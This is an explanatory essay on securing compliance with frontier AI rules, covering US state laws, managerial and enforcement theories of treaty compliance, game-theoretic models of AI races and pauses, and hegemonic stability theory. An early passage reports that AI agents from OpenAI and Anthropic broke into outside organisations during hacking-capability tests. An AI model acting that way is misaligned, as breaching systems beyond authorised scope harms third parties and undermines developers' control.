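# How compliance with frontier AI rules could be secured: a leading power or shared institutions

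## What would count as complying with a frontier AI rule, and who could make it happen?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. A handful of companies in the United States, China and Europe do that work, as Tallberg, Erman and colleagues observed in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but its long-term consequences will be global. Governments and some of the companies have begun to set rules for frontier AI. Those rules do little unless the parties they apply to follow them, and people disagree about how to achieve this. Some expect compliance when a leading developer, state or coalition sets the terms and uses its advantages to reward and punish. Others expect it when many states agree on, monitor and enforce the rules together.

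The question became pressing in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, the evaluation organisation METR reported in August. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi, Scott Singer and others expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, found no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion in the incidents that developers had disclosed. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and other executives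 joined the call. A company or state that slows down will want to know that its rivals are slowing down too. President Trump opposed both pacing and binding rules, according to Wiblin's advocacy podcast *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, though four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slowed development.

### What the rules demand

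Laws enacted in three American states show what frontier AI rules usually require. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for an incident report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In Illinois, the framework must also cover cybersecurity and the risks of a company's internal use of its own models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Several bills in Congress would also require models to be evaluated before release, but Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reported in November 2026 that none had become law and that federal policy still relied on voluntary safeguards.

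A stricter kind of rule would limit training itself or forbid certain dangerous capabilities. One such rule, called the training-run rule here, would forbid any training run above a set amount of compute without an outside safety evaluation. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and compute is the computing power it uses, often counted in operations (FLOP).

None of the three state laws goes this far, though Illinois comes closest. From 2028, it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act, and a company can start any number of training runs between audits.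 Anthropic's draft federal bill would have outside evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, regularly review each large developer and its models. According to Baker Botts, the government could then ask a judge to halt a model's release or use, but only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

Even a one-sentence rule leaves questions to settle before anyone can call a developer compliant. Does later fine-tuning count towards the total? Is an evaluator "outside" if the developer chooses and pays it? Must the developer wait for a favourable result? As written, the training-run rule requires only an evaluation, so a company that receives an alarming one and trains the model anyway has complied.

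### States and developers

One government's law is not enough, according to Tallberg and colleagues, because the harms of AI cross borders and the companies that develop it can operate in several jurisdictions. A state with looser rules may also gain a competitive edge, which tempts others to loosen theirs. Compliance is therefore needed at two levels. States have to keep their promises to one another, and developers have to obey their governments. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, calls the link between these levels "implementation", meaning the domestic laws, agencies and enforcement that a state uses to put an international commitment into practice.

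Either a developer or a state can break the training-run rule. Suppose a treaty contains the rule, and a company splits one large run into two that each stay just under the threshold, hiding the connection. Its government has passed the required law, pays inspectors and fines the company when it finds out. The company has cheated, but whether the state has broken the treaty depends on the wording. The state has complied if the treaty obliges it to pass and enforce a law, but not if the treaty obliges it to guarantee that no unevaluated run takes place on its territory. Suppose instead that the government passes the law but exempts a defence laboratory, which trains a very large model with no outside evaluation. The laboratory breaks no law that applies to it, but the state is in breach of the treaty.

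The remedies also differ. A government can use courts, inspectors and fines against a developer, although these can be weak. New York's act covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of any covered company's annual revenue. A developer that expected a large gain from an early start might simply pay the fine. No international court or police force can compel countries to obey, and theorists disagree about why countries still keep most of their promises.

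### Compliance, effectiveness, depth and participation

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whether or not the rule caused it. The whaling treaties show why the cause matters. Raustiala writes that for most of their history, they set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas changed the industry's behaviour very little. The Soviet Union was also later found to have falsified its figures. Compliance can also be accidental. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, their pollution fell, and they met many of their environmental commitments without taking any action to do so. A chip shortage could similarly produce compliance with the training-run rule.

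Effectiveness is how far a rule changes behaviour or reduces the problem it addresses. Raustiala prefers to measure the change in behaviour, because many other things affect whether the problem gets better. The training-run rule could change behaviour without reducing the problem if developers bought evaluations they would not otherwise have bought, but the evaluators still missed the dangerous capability.

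A rule can be effective even when most people break it. Raustiala gives the example of speed limits, which most drivers exceed but which still seem to hold speeds down. After Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of reasonable driving, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months. This is fairly weak evidence, since most of the fast drivers came from other states, perhaps drawn by the lack of a limit.

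Depth is how far a rule makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate it with a school orchestra that has lost three-quarters of its rehearsals but makes about as few mistakes as the orchestra of a rival district that has not cut its support for music. The orchestra may have switched to easier pieces, so its performance doesn't show that rehearsals are useless, as a school board member concludes. States likewise choose their treaties, so a good compliance record may mean only that those treaties required little change.

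An example with invented numbers illustrates this for the training-run rule. Suppose that next year, without the rule, developers worldwide would carry out 20 training runs above 10²⁶ operations, none of them above 10²⁸, and would voluntarily put 4 through an outside evaluation. Suppose also that 8 of the 20 runs, including 2 of the 4 evaluated, would take place in states willing to join a strict treaty.

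| Version of the rule | Runs covered | Extra evaluations demanded (depth) | Compliance | Extra evaluations that result (effectiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁸, every state joins | 0 | 0 | Full | 0 |
| Threshold of 10²⁶, every state joins, developers have 14 runs evaluated | 20 | 16 | 70% | 10 |
| Threshold of 10²⁶, only the willing states join, all their developers obey | 8 | 6 | 100% | 6 |

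The version that developers break three times in ten achieves the most, and full compliance with the 10²⁸ version achieves nothing that year. That version might matter later, once training runs grow large enough to reach the threshold. A deep rule could also become shallow, even with perfect compliance, if developers learn to produce equally dangerous systems with less compute.

Putnam (2019) argues that dismissing compliance as hardly worth measuring is an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. She has a point, since without the 70 per cent in the table nobody could work out what the rule had achieved or where it was failing.

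The last line of the table depends on participation, meaning which states or companies accept the rule. As the economist Barrett stresses in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, a state has to comply only with treaties it has joined, and it can usually leave after giving notice. Those who stay outside can free-ride on others' restraint, and they may also attract the activity that the rule restricts. If developers moved 3 of the 8 covered runs abroad to escape evaluation, compliance among the members would remain at 100 per cent while the extra evaluations fell from 6 to 3.

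Full membership doesn't prove that a treaty works, either. Barrett notes that when a treaty needs everyone's consent, the parties can free-ride by all promising too little. Negotiators may then have to choose between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one.

It is uncertain how hard that choice is in practice. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined ratifications of more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is There a 'Depth versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* Their working paper found that specific obligations had only a small and statistically insignificant negative effect on membership. The published version found that specific obligations do limit participation, but found no such effect for monitoring and enforcement. If the published result carried over to AI, a precise compute threshold would deter some states from joining, but inspections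 would deter few. It may well not carry over, because a state could regard its largest AI laboratories as military assets, and environmental inspectors rarely visit sites of that kind.

### Who could secure compliance

The two answers to who should secure compliance lie at opposite ends of a scale, which measures how widely states share control of a rule. In leader-driven governance, one actor or a small coalition sets the rules and secures compliance with its own resources. In multilateral governance, many states agree on rules that bind them all, and they share the monitoring and enforcement. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses John Ruggie's older definition of multilateralism as the coordination of three or more states under general principles of conduct. The scale does not measure how strict a rule is. Natorski describes the international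 commitments on AI so far as soft law, which is not legally binding.

Four forms of governance run from the leader-driven end to the multilateral one.

| Form | Who writes the rule | Who watches | Who punishes | Does it bind its author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dominant company | The company | Its staff and the evaluators it admits | The company, by refusing access or contracts | Only while the company chooses |
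| A dominant state with allies | The leading state, after consulting its allies | Its agencies, with allied help | The leader and its allies, by withholding technology or markets | It can bind the leader's companies; the state itself stays free to change it |
| Two rival powers acting jointly | Both, by bargaining | Each watches the other | Each, by dropping its own restraint | Yes, while each fears the other's response |
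| A near-universal institution | The member states | A common inspectorate | The members together | Yes, though a state may refuse to join or may leave |

A dominant company could adopt the training-run rule immediately and make it a condition for its business partners, but it could not make a rival that needs nothing from it comply. To bind rivals, it has to turn to a government, as Anthropic did with its draft bill, which would bind Anthropic and the other largest developers. Anthropic still gains something from writing the bill, because the draft would override some of the state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

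A dominant state has more to withhold, and the usual example is advanced chips, which it can restrict through export controls. Part of the difficulty for the United States is that, as of November 2026, it had no binding federal rule of this kind, so it would be pressing other countries to adopt a training-run rule that it did not yet impose on its own developers.

In an agreement between two rival powers, in practice the United States and China, each would comply because the other might otherwise resume unrestricted training. The agreement would not meet Ruggie's definition of multilateralism. It would look much like leader-driven governance to a third country, which would have had no part in writing the rule.

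A near-universal institution, such as the AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency that some scholars have proposed, would give all its members a say in the rules and bind them all. But those rules would tend to be less demanding, because governments that expect to be bound by a rule can ensure their own compliance by setting the standard low, as Raustiala observes of treaties in general. A leading power writing rules for others has less reason to weaken them, and could set the compute threshold where it thought the danger began. But if that power is also home to many of the largest training runs, a strict rule from which it exempts itself would leave those runs unevaluated.

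## Why do states obey rules that no higher authority enforces?

The American legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations keep almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time. Realists, who explain international politics by power and self-interest, believe that states keep their word only while it suits them. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that nobody can prove either claim. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, a record that is hard to express as a rate of compliance.

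Chayes and Chayes assume that states are generally inclined to comply, because they found this assumption more useful for improving compliance. Governments save effort by following a rule they have already adopted instead of weighing its costs and benefits each time. They also negotiate treaties, often for years, to suit their interests before they sign. And officials feel obliged to obey the law, including treaties. According to Chayes and Chayes, the strongest evidence for this sense of obligation is that governments draft treaties carefully, which would be pointless if they felt free to ignore them. But a government that only feared retaliation would draft just as carefully.

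### Breaches as problems to manage

If states mostly want to comply, most breaches need an explanation other than deliberate cheating. Chayes and Chayes point to ambiguous rules, states' lack of capacity and the time that change takes. These explanations are the core of the managerial view, which holds that clarifying rules and helping states comply works better than punishment for most breaches.

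The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, shows how ambiguous rules lead to disputes. It allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the edge. More detailed drafting does not always help, because precise wording creates loopholes. AI rules raise a similar dispute over whether later fine-tuning counts towards a compute threshold.

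A state's capacity to comply matters most when it promises to control other people's behaviour. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide means controlling power stations and drivers, which takes laws, expertise and money. Even rich states fall short. UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany. Most frontier AI rules also require states to control others, since companies do most of the training.

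A state can look less compliant than it is because carrying out a treaty takes time. The START treaty, for example, gave the United States and the Soviet Union seven years to make their agreed cuts in nuclear weapons, so a count in the third year would have been poor evidence of whether either would comply.

Downs and colleagues summarise the managerial remedies as better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and transparency. Chayes and Chayes expect transparency to deter even deliberate cheats, because a state gains less from a breach that others will probably discover. They distrust sanctions, which are costly and work mainly against weak states. They also consider sanctions suspect as a way of enforcing treaties because only major powers can impose them alone, an objection that applies directly to governance by a leading power.

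Chayes and Chayes also think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. Their best example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which was widely regarded as a deliberate breach of the ABM Treaty. The United States protested for years but never seriously considered withdrawing, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty survived a serious violation, but the United States had tied progress on new arms agreements to the radar's removal, so the case can equally be read as a mild punishment that worked.

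### Deeper rules and stronger punishment

Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply and that enforcement has played little part, but they attribute this to shallow treaties. On the enforcement view, states obey demanding rules only when others detect and punish breaches.

A model of two countries illustrates how the depth of a treaty affects the punishment needed to enforce it. Without a treaty, each country would charge a 100 per cent tariff. Both value gains in the next period at 95 per cent of gains now. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a country that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and so need longer retaliation, and even endless retaliation cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

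Arms control history partly fits this theory. SALT II, a US–Soviet agreement on nuclear missiles and bombers, allowed a 40 per cent increase in missiles with several warheads, and its limits closely matched what both sides already planned. Later treaties required deep cuts without formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt that these treaties count against the theory, because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. They may be right, but excluding the deepest agreements also makes the theory harder to refute.

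In trade, at least, a leading state's threats helped to produce shared enforcement. Under the GATT, the World Trade Organization's predecessor, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members used formal sanctions only once. The WTO has more demanding rules and authorises retaliation unless its members unanimously object. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to the GATT, and the economists Bayard and Elliott credit that strategy with building support for a stronger multilateral system.

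Ambiguity and weak capacity also fail to explain some well-known breaches. After the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons despite a 33,000-ton limit, and Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 per cent larger than announced. Rich fishing nations could have monitored their fleets but saw little reason to restrain their fishermen when other states would not.

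Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Managerial writers credit transparency, since inspectors can see a tank much more easily than a discharge at night. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since ports could detain ships for violations that inspectors detected.

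*On Compliance*, published three years before this criticism, already contains part of a managerial reply, which is that a shallow treaty may be the start of a deeper one. The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution committed its members only to cooperate, but protocols limited sulphur dioxide in 1985 and nitrogen oxides in 1988. Downs and colleagues respond that in trade and European integration, enforcement grew as the rules deepened. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but they object that nobody knows how to produce such changes on purpose.

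### Reputation, domestic politics and legitimacy

Realism dominated research on international relations after the Second World War and pushed the study of compliance to the margins (Simmons 1998, *Compliance with International Agreements*). Several accounts developed since then don't fit neatly into either the managerial view or the enforcement view.

States obey such rules partly to protect their reputations. A state that breaks one promise will find it harder to make the next agreement, so even a selfish government has a reason to keep a treaty it dislikes. This reason holds only if the state expects to need its partners' trust later. A government that believed advanced AI would soon make it far more powerful than its rivals might care much less about that trust.

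Domestic politics can also make a government keep its commitments. Xinyuan Dai has studied this kind of enforcement in regimes that have no formal enforcement provisions. The Reagan administration wanted a space-based missile defence, but it tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty rather than abandon it, because abandoning it would have done too much political damage at home. Domestic pressure can also favour cheating. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders deliberately keep trade penalties low enough that they can break the rules when an important industry demands protection. AI companies that stood to lose from a training limit could make similar demands.

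States may also obey rules because they regard them as legitimate, meaning that the right people made them in the right way. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States sought the approval of the Organization of American States before it blockaded Cuba. Robert Kennedy later said that the vote changed his country's position from an outlaw's to that of a country acting lawfully with twenty allies. On this account, states should comply better with rules they helped to write, which favours multilateral governance. This prediction is hard to test because states that help to write a rule also tend to make it easier for themselves to follow.

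### Cheating when the game repeats

The enforcement argument rests on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple model from game theory. Suppose two states agree to limit training, and in each round each state either keeps the limit or cheats. Each gets 3 if both keep it and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In a single round, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the other complies, and 1 rather than 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would have got 3 by complying.

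Repetition can change this. Suppose that each state keeps the limit until it finds the other cheating, and then cheats forever. How well the threat works depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of one unit of gain in the next round. A state that keeps the limit forever gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

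5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator, 2, is what a state gains by cheating for one round. The denominator, 4, is the difference between the payoff from cheating unanswered and the payoff from being punished. A state will therefore keep the limit if it values a gain in the next round at least half as much as the same gain now. The discount factor also covers the chance that there will be no next round, so even a perfectly patient state would have a discount factor of 0.5 if the rivalry had an even chance of ending after every round.

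If cheating goes unseen for four rounds, the cheat gets 5 in each round before the punishment starts. Restraint is then at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ⁴, so δ⁴ must be at least 0.5 and δ at least 0.84. A gain in the next round must now be worth at least 84 per cent of the same gain today. For a perfectly patient state, this means the chance of the rivalry ending after any round can be no more than 16 per cent.

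For example, a state with a discount factor of 0.6 values permanent restraint at 7.5. It would get only 6.5 by cheating if the other side noticed after one round, but 11.2 if the other side noticed after four. Faster detection can therefore keep an agreement from failing even if the governments become no more patient or trusting.

The threat of punishment makes cooperation possible when states give enough weight to future payoffs, but it does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat, cheating remains the best reply, so each must also expect the other to cooperate.

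### Decisive breaches and costly punishments

The calculation assumes that the victim can still punish the cheat later. A breach of a training limit might instead give the cheat a lasting, decisive advantage. Suppose this happens with probability p before the other side responds, and the cheat then gets 5 in every later round. With detection after one round, the condition for restraint becomes δ(1 − p) ≥ 0.5. If p is 0.25, the discount factor must be at least 0.67. If p is 0.5 or more, no discount factor below 1 satisfies the condition, so making governments more patient does not help.

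Punishment also hurts the state that carries it out. After discovering a breach, the victim would get 3 a round if it forgave the cheat and both returned to the agreement, but only 1 a round while it carried out its threat. If the cheat expects to be forgiven, the threat does little to deter it. Shorter punishments hurt the punisher less and are sometimes enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds of mutual cheating followed by a return to the agreement are enough to deter a breach that the other side notices after one round. But if the punishment is to resume an AI race, the punisher also takes on whatever danger made it want the limit.

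### Models of AI races and agreements

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes these difficulties in a model of two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both companies' profits, and the danger does not fall as the gap widens. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

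Whether the companies race or pace themselves, developing AI only as fast as safety research advances, depends on the size of the risk. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. If the effective disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing. Between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing is possible. Above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

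Fudenberg and Koh then let each company hide its newest model until it deploys it. At intermediate risk, the companies can sustain pacing only if the delay before deployment is below a maximum, much as in the four-round calculation. At high risk, they can sustain it however long the delay, because fear of disaster largely replaces punishment as a deterrent, provided that both companies recognise the danger. In the model, both have the same knowledge of the risk, whereas real developers and governments disagree about it. Roussel (2026) makes a related argument about states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, contending that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

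A second model, from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), deals with a breach that nobody can punish afterwards. A leading country and a follower, such as the United States and China, agree to pause development. If one secretly resumes, it succeeds unless its rival finds out within a limited time and restarts its own programme. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from a race. A country gets 3.2 if its breach goes unanswered and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. The threat to restart is credible because the rival does better by racing than by waiting.

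With those values, a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter a breach. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, so a government that feared even one successful breach would want much closer monitoring.

The time to respond to cheating also shrinks as a pause goes on. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a secret programme can catch up faster the later it starts. A follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it started at the beginning, but only 5.7 months if it started after two years. Faster cheating requires more intensive monitoring, and by month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. Closely matched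 rivals have even less time, since a follower six months behind but with the leader's computing power could catch up in 4.4 months.

These dates are illustrative. Gan says there is no evidence to guide how much value the model's countries place on survival and control, and takes the lag and catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would be overtaken but would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If reaching that level first were all that mattered, the follower's breach would not be decisive.

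*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* suggests comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. This test is useful because an agreement with good inspectors can still fail if it leaves a cheating state able to build a large lead quickly.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, is more pessimistic. It argues that repeated play cannot sustain cooperation on AI because this would require patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can cooperate even when they observe each other's actions after a delay. But Fudenberg and Koh, like Gan, study only two players, and Dasdan is right that a larger group has more trouble cooperating, because each member's restraint achieves less.

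### What the theories predict for AI

Both views predict good compliance with a rule that only requires outside testing. Paying for an evaluation costs little compared with training a frontier model, so enforcement theorists would expect modest penalties to be enough. Managerial theorists would expect any breaches to come from unclear definitions, too few qualified evaluators or too little time for developers to prepare, so they would recommend guidance and help.

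The enforcement and managerial views lead to different predictions when a bad result can delay or stop a model. On the enforcement view, the developer most likely to cheat is a leading one with a valuable model almost ready, and its government may be tempted to ignore the breach. On the managerial view, most breaches should still come from developers and states with little experience or money. A record of who broke the rule would help show which view was right.

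A strict limit on training would require much more of states. Managerial theorists would probably start with declarations of computing power and a loose limit, then tighten it as governments gained experience. They could tolerate small overruns, as the ABM Treaty's parties did, although Chayes and Chayes expect stricter standards where each side depends heavily on the other's performance. Enforcement theorists would expect states to keep to the loose limit but break the tight one, unless other states could detect a breach in time and ensure that the violator did not benefit from it. They would also expect many states to refuse a tight limit from the start. If the experience with tankers applies to AI, a limit tied to visible equipment would work better than one tied to activity inside a laboratory.

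A leading power might be able to punish a breach faster than a large group of states. But if it exempted its own laboratories, then according to the legitimacy account, other states would feel less obliged to obey and the leading power would have to rely more on threats.

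## Does lasting cooperation need a dominant state?

A state that punishes a treaty-breaker bears a burden, while states that took no part share the benefit, so each state would prefer that another do it. According to hegemonic stability theory, cooperation lasts when one state, the hegemon, has enough power to supply and enforce international rules largely by itself. If the theory is right, a frontier AI rule will last only while some state is able and willing to uphold it.

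### Where the theory comes from

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the theory its first case in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of the 1930s became so severe because no country stabilised the world economy by lending to countries in crisis and continuing to buy their goods. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States could afford it but declined.

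After 1945 the United States took on the role, and the world economy fared much better. Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, attributed the improvement to American leadership, better economic knowledge, or both. One failure and one success are too few cases to separate the two causes.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner applied the idea to trade in 1976. He argued that a large, advanced economy gains from open markets and can reward countries that open theirs and punish those that refuse. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, state the general claim that the distribution of power among states is the main influence on the character of the international economy. Krasner's evidence was mixed. Trade opened up as Britain rose in the nineteenth century and again under the United States after 1945. But it stayed open after 1900, when Britain was declining,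 and closed between the wars, when the United States was already the largest economy. Krasner's explanation for these mismatches was that governments tend to keep old policies until a crisis forces a change. That is plausible, but allowing for delays of decades makes the theory hard to refute.

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) extended the argument to international order as a whole. In Gilpin's account, the victor of a great war writes rules that suit it and provides enough security and economic stability for others to accept them. Eventually the order costs more to maintain than the leader can afford, rivals catch up, and one of them challenges the leader.

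These accounts do not explain how the leader gets others to cooperate. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. A benevolent leader provides something that benefits everyone because its own share of the benefit makes this worthwhile, while a coercive leader forces the others to contribute. Both versions assume that states cannot organise to supply the benefit together, and that it is a public good, meaning that nobody can withhold it from those who did not contribute.

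### What a leader gains by acting alone

An example with invented numbers shows how the two versions differ. Suppose ten states could each restrain their AI development. A state that does so gives up 10, and every state, including that one, gains 3 from the reduced danger. Each state's restraint therefore brings the world a total benefit of 30, while the state itself gives up 10.

Even so, an ordinary state that restrains itself gives up 10 and gets back only 3, which leaves it 7 worse off than if it hadn't, however many others join in. If all ten states restrain themselves, each gets 30 − 10 = 20, but any one of them could get 27 by cheating while the other nine complied.

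If a leader with four times as much to lose from an AI disaster replaces one of the ten, each act of restraint is worth 12 to it. It gains 12 − 10 = 2 by acting alone, so it acts, and the other nine gain 3 each without restraining themselves. The weakness of this benevolent version as a way of securing compliance is that the leader restrains only itself, so the world gets one act of restraint out of a possible ten.

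To obtain the other nine, the leader has to change what the other states gain or lose. An ordinary state loses 7 by restraining itself, while the leader gains 12. The leader could therefore pay each of them 8 and still gain 4 from each. It could also threaten each with a penalty of 8. If the threat works, the leader never has to carry it out, and coercion can leave its targets better off, since the ordinary states get 20 each instead of 3.

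A dominant state can also leave the others worse off. Suppose each act of restraint were worth only 0.5 to an ordinary state. If all ten complied, that state would gain 5 and give up 10, a net loss of 5, yet the threat of a penalty of 10 would still make it comply. The leader would gain as much as before. High compliance with a hegemon's rule therefore doesn't prove that the rule benefits the states that follow it.

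Size alone does not make a state willing to lead. The state furthest ahead in AI may also have the most to lose by slowing down. If restraint meant giving up 15 instead of 10, the leader would not act alone, even though it gains four times as much from restraint as anyone else.

### How a small group can replace the leader

Snidal rejects the assumption that states cannot organise. In the earlier example of ten ordinary states, with no leader, if n states restrain themselves, each of them gets 3n − 10 and each of the others gets 3n.

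| States that restrain themselves | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | none outside | 200 |

Four states are enough for the group to gain from restraint. In general, the size of the smallest group that gains is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit to each state, rounded up. A rule that demands more restraint needs a larger group if it raises the cost by a larger proportion than the benefit. For example, with a cost of 20 and a benefit of 3, the group would need seven members.

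A member of the four might still be tempted to leave, since it would get 9 if the other three continued. But those three would then lose 1 each, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing. Each of the four therefore knows that the group would collapse without it. The original four would continue without a fifth member, however, so that state would get 5 inside the group and 12 outside. The smallest workable group is thus the easiest to hold together, but it achieves only 80 of the possible 200. It can grow only with an extra inducement, such as trade penalties on outsiders.

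A declining hegemon could be one of the four. Suppose each act of restraint is now worth 9 to it, so it no longer acts alone. With three ordinary partners it gets 36 − 10 = 26, up from the 2 it got as sole provider. Those three partners would not have joined it earlier, because each got 3 by leaving the work to the leader and would have got only 2 by helping. With a fourth partner, they would have gained by joining, so decline is not always necessary. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, consider Snidal's defence of his argument unsound but reach a similar conclusion with their own model, in which even the hegemon may benefit from its decline.

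This arithmetic depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that every state's restraint reduces the danger equally. If a single reckless developer could cause the whole disaster, four careful states would achieve little unless they included every state able to build such a system. The second is that members cannot exclude outsiders from the benefits. Outsiders would also gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, but members can withhold advanced models or shared safety research from them, which makes free-riding less attractive.

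*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of the G7 group of large industrial democracies, describes how a few powerful states could act together as a "group hegemon". It argues that they would also need an institution, because otherwise distrust, poor information and the temptation to break promises would return.

### How cooperation can outlast its founder

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) explains what such an institution contributes. He studies regimes, meaning the principles, rules and decision procedures that govern states' conduct in one area. He accepts the realist assumption that states are selfish but argues that cooperation can still survive a hegemon's decline.

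Keohane starts with a bargaining problem in which soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while drying the washing indoors would cost the laundry $20,000. Even if the factory has the right to pollute, the laundry can pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop, and both will be better off. The economist Ronald Coase concluded that no government needs to impose such bargains. But his argument requires clear legal rights, full information and costless bargaining, and states have none of these. Keohane argues that governments build regimes to make up for some of what is missing.

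In the group of four, each member gains 2 per round from joint restraint. If meeting, negotiating and checking on one another takes 3 per round from each member, they will not cooperate, although all of them want the result. If a permanent organisation reduces this to 1, each member has a net gain of 1. It can do so because its members settle the main rules once and then apply them to many cases, and because they have a regular forum and a staff to prepare agreements.

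Information matters most in Keohane's account. Governments hesitate over treaties for the same reason people hesitate to buy used cars, which is that the other side knows about problems they cannot see. A regime gives governments a standard for judging one another, and its staff can supply facts that no single member controls. Keohane adds that open governments make better partners. A secretive government may intend to comply and still fail to convince anyone, which would be a handicap in any deal about secret AI laboratories.

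Regimes also link issues. Keohane imagines a government whose nut and bolt manufacturers want protection from imports. A quota might look worthwhile on its own, but it would break the trade rules and could reduce the country's foreign sales of semiconductors. Formal retaliation is rare because each victim hopes that another will retaliate instead, so Keohane explains compliance more by the damage to a rule-breaker's reputation.

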